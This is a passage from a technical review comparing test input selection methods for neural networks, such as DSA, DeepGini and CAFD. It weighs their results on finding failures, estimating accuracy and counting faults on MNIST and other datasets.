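Its image data are MNIST and Udacity, a set of road pictures for predicting steering angles. The other data are Android apps and film reviews. It does not include CIFAR-10, SVHN or STL-10, so its results apply to them only by analogy.

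DSA was the best method for finding failures in classification. On average, 105 of 125 selected inputs were failures, compared with 59 for DeepGini. DSA was in the statistically best group in 21 of the 22 classification settings. The table shows the average number of failures for LeNet-5 on MNIST. Each shifted set is half original and half shifted images, except the one with a changed mix of digits.

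| Test set | Accuracy | Random choice | DeepGini | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 98.7% | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 |
| Changed mix of digits | 99.0% | 1.8 | 46.8 | 55.3 |
| With corrupted digits | 92.1% | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 |
| With digits from EMNIST, another collection | 92.8% | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 |
| With attacked digits | 50.1% | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 |

DSA's lead was largest on corrupted digits and digits from another collection, probably because failures there are often on images unlike the training set, which surprise scores are designed to detect. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods changed little between kinds of shift.

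DSA probably would not lead on CIFAR-10. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the original images, it scored 42% for the ResNet-20, compared with 54% for DeepGini. On SVHN, DSA scored 69% and DeepGini 73%. DSA is also slow because it stores the network's signals for the whole training set. On the seven MNIST settings, it took 975 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for DeepGini.

Images that were good for finding failures were not the best for retraining. Retraining on the images KMNC chose raised classification accuracy most, by 4.4 points on average, while retraining on DSA's choices lowered it by 0.3 points.

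### Finding failures and estimating accuracy conflict

Suppose a model misclassifies 500 images in a pool of 10,000, so its accuracy is 95%. A tester labels the 100 images that a selection method ranks highest and finds 60 failures. A random 100 would contain about five, so the method is very good at finding failures. But applying the sample's 60% failure rate to the whole pool would put the model's accuracy at only 40%.

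The tester cannot correct this figure without more information. A weaker method applied to a pool with 2,000 failures could also find 60 failures in the first 100 images it selects. The result proves only that at least 60 of the pool's 10,000 images, or 0.6%, are failures.

The same problem appears in Zhang and colleagues' classification results. The failure counts for the first three methods are calculated from their tables.

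| Method | Failures among 125 selected inputs | Average error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 15.6 | 2.0 points |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.2 points |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 points |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 points |
| DSA | 105.1 | 73.1 points |

On the MNIST set with corrupted digits, the images selected with DSA implied an accuracy of about 6%, while the network's actual accuracy was 92%. On the attacked set, selecting images by neuron coverage found so few failures that a network with 50% accuracy looked almost perfect.

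Random choice also beat four methods designed to estimate accuracy. One of them, DeepEST, was off by 22.7 points, probably because it uses surprise to choose images and picks too many that the classifier gets wrong. Another, cross entropy-based sampling, beat random choice only when the mix of classes had changed, with an error of 1.1 points against 1.6. It also needs signals from a suitable layer, and Hu and colleagues found that the best layer varied between networks.

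A tester who wants both results can split the budget. After labelling the 100 suspicious images, the tester labels 400 more, picked at random from the remaining 9,900. If 18 of these are failures, the rate in the rest of the pool is about 4.5%, and

estimated failure rate = (60 + 9,900 × 0.045) / 10,000 = 5.1%

The estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. This error comes entirely from the random images, because the tester knows the exact number of failures among the first 100. The estimate is valid regardless of how well the selection method works.

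### Counting faults by clustering failures

Zhang and colleagues estimate the number of faults by grouping similar failures and counting the groups. For images, they take features from a ResNet-50, compress them with UMAP and find dense groups with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN.

Retraining a network on 85% of the failures in one group raised its accuracy on the rest of that group by 67 points on MNIST and 87 points on the Udacity road pictures. Accuracy on the other groups rose by 21 and 19 points, respectively. The groups therefore reflect real differences between failures, but they are not entirely separate faults, because retraining on one group also helps the others. This test covered only three groups per dataset.

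The quality of the groups depends heavily on the features. On film reviews, one quality score was 0.92 with features from one language model and 0.11 with features from another. The counts may omit a failure that resembles no other, because DBSCAN leaves isolated points out of its groups. The published counts also contain at least one apparent error. For one Android model, the table lists about five faults for a method that found no failures.

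Counting faults instead of failures can change which method looks best. On the MNIST set with attacked digits, every input DSA selected was a failure, but together they represented only 6.8 faults on average. DeepGini found slightly fewer failures but 16.5 faults. Random choice found half as many failures as DSA but 11.3 faults. A tester who wants to know what is wrong with the model would learn more there from DeepGini, or even from random choice, than from DSA.

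Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) say in *CAFD* that comparing selection methods by their failure counts is highly misleading. They group failures from the training and test sets in a similar way and count a fault as found once the selection includes at least one image from its group. More images from the same group don't raise the score.

CAFD uses CLIP to match each image with short descriptions of what it shows. It calculates from the training images how often the model fails when each description applies, and combines these failure rates with the model's class scores, the model's uncertainty and distances between images. On three datasets, including ImageNet, CAFD found 18.3% more faults on average than competing methods.
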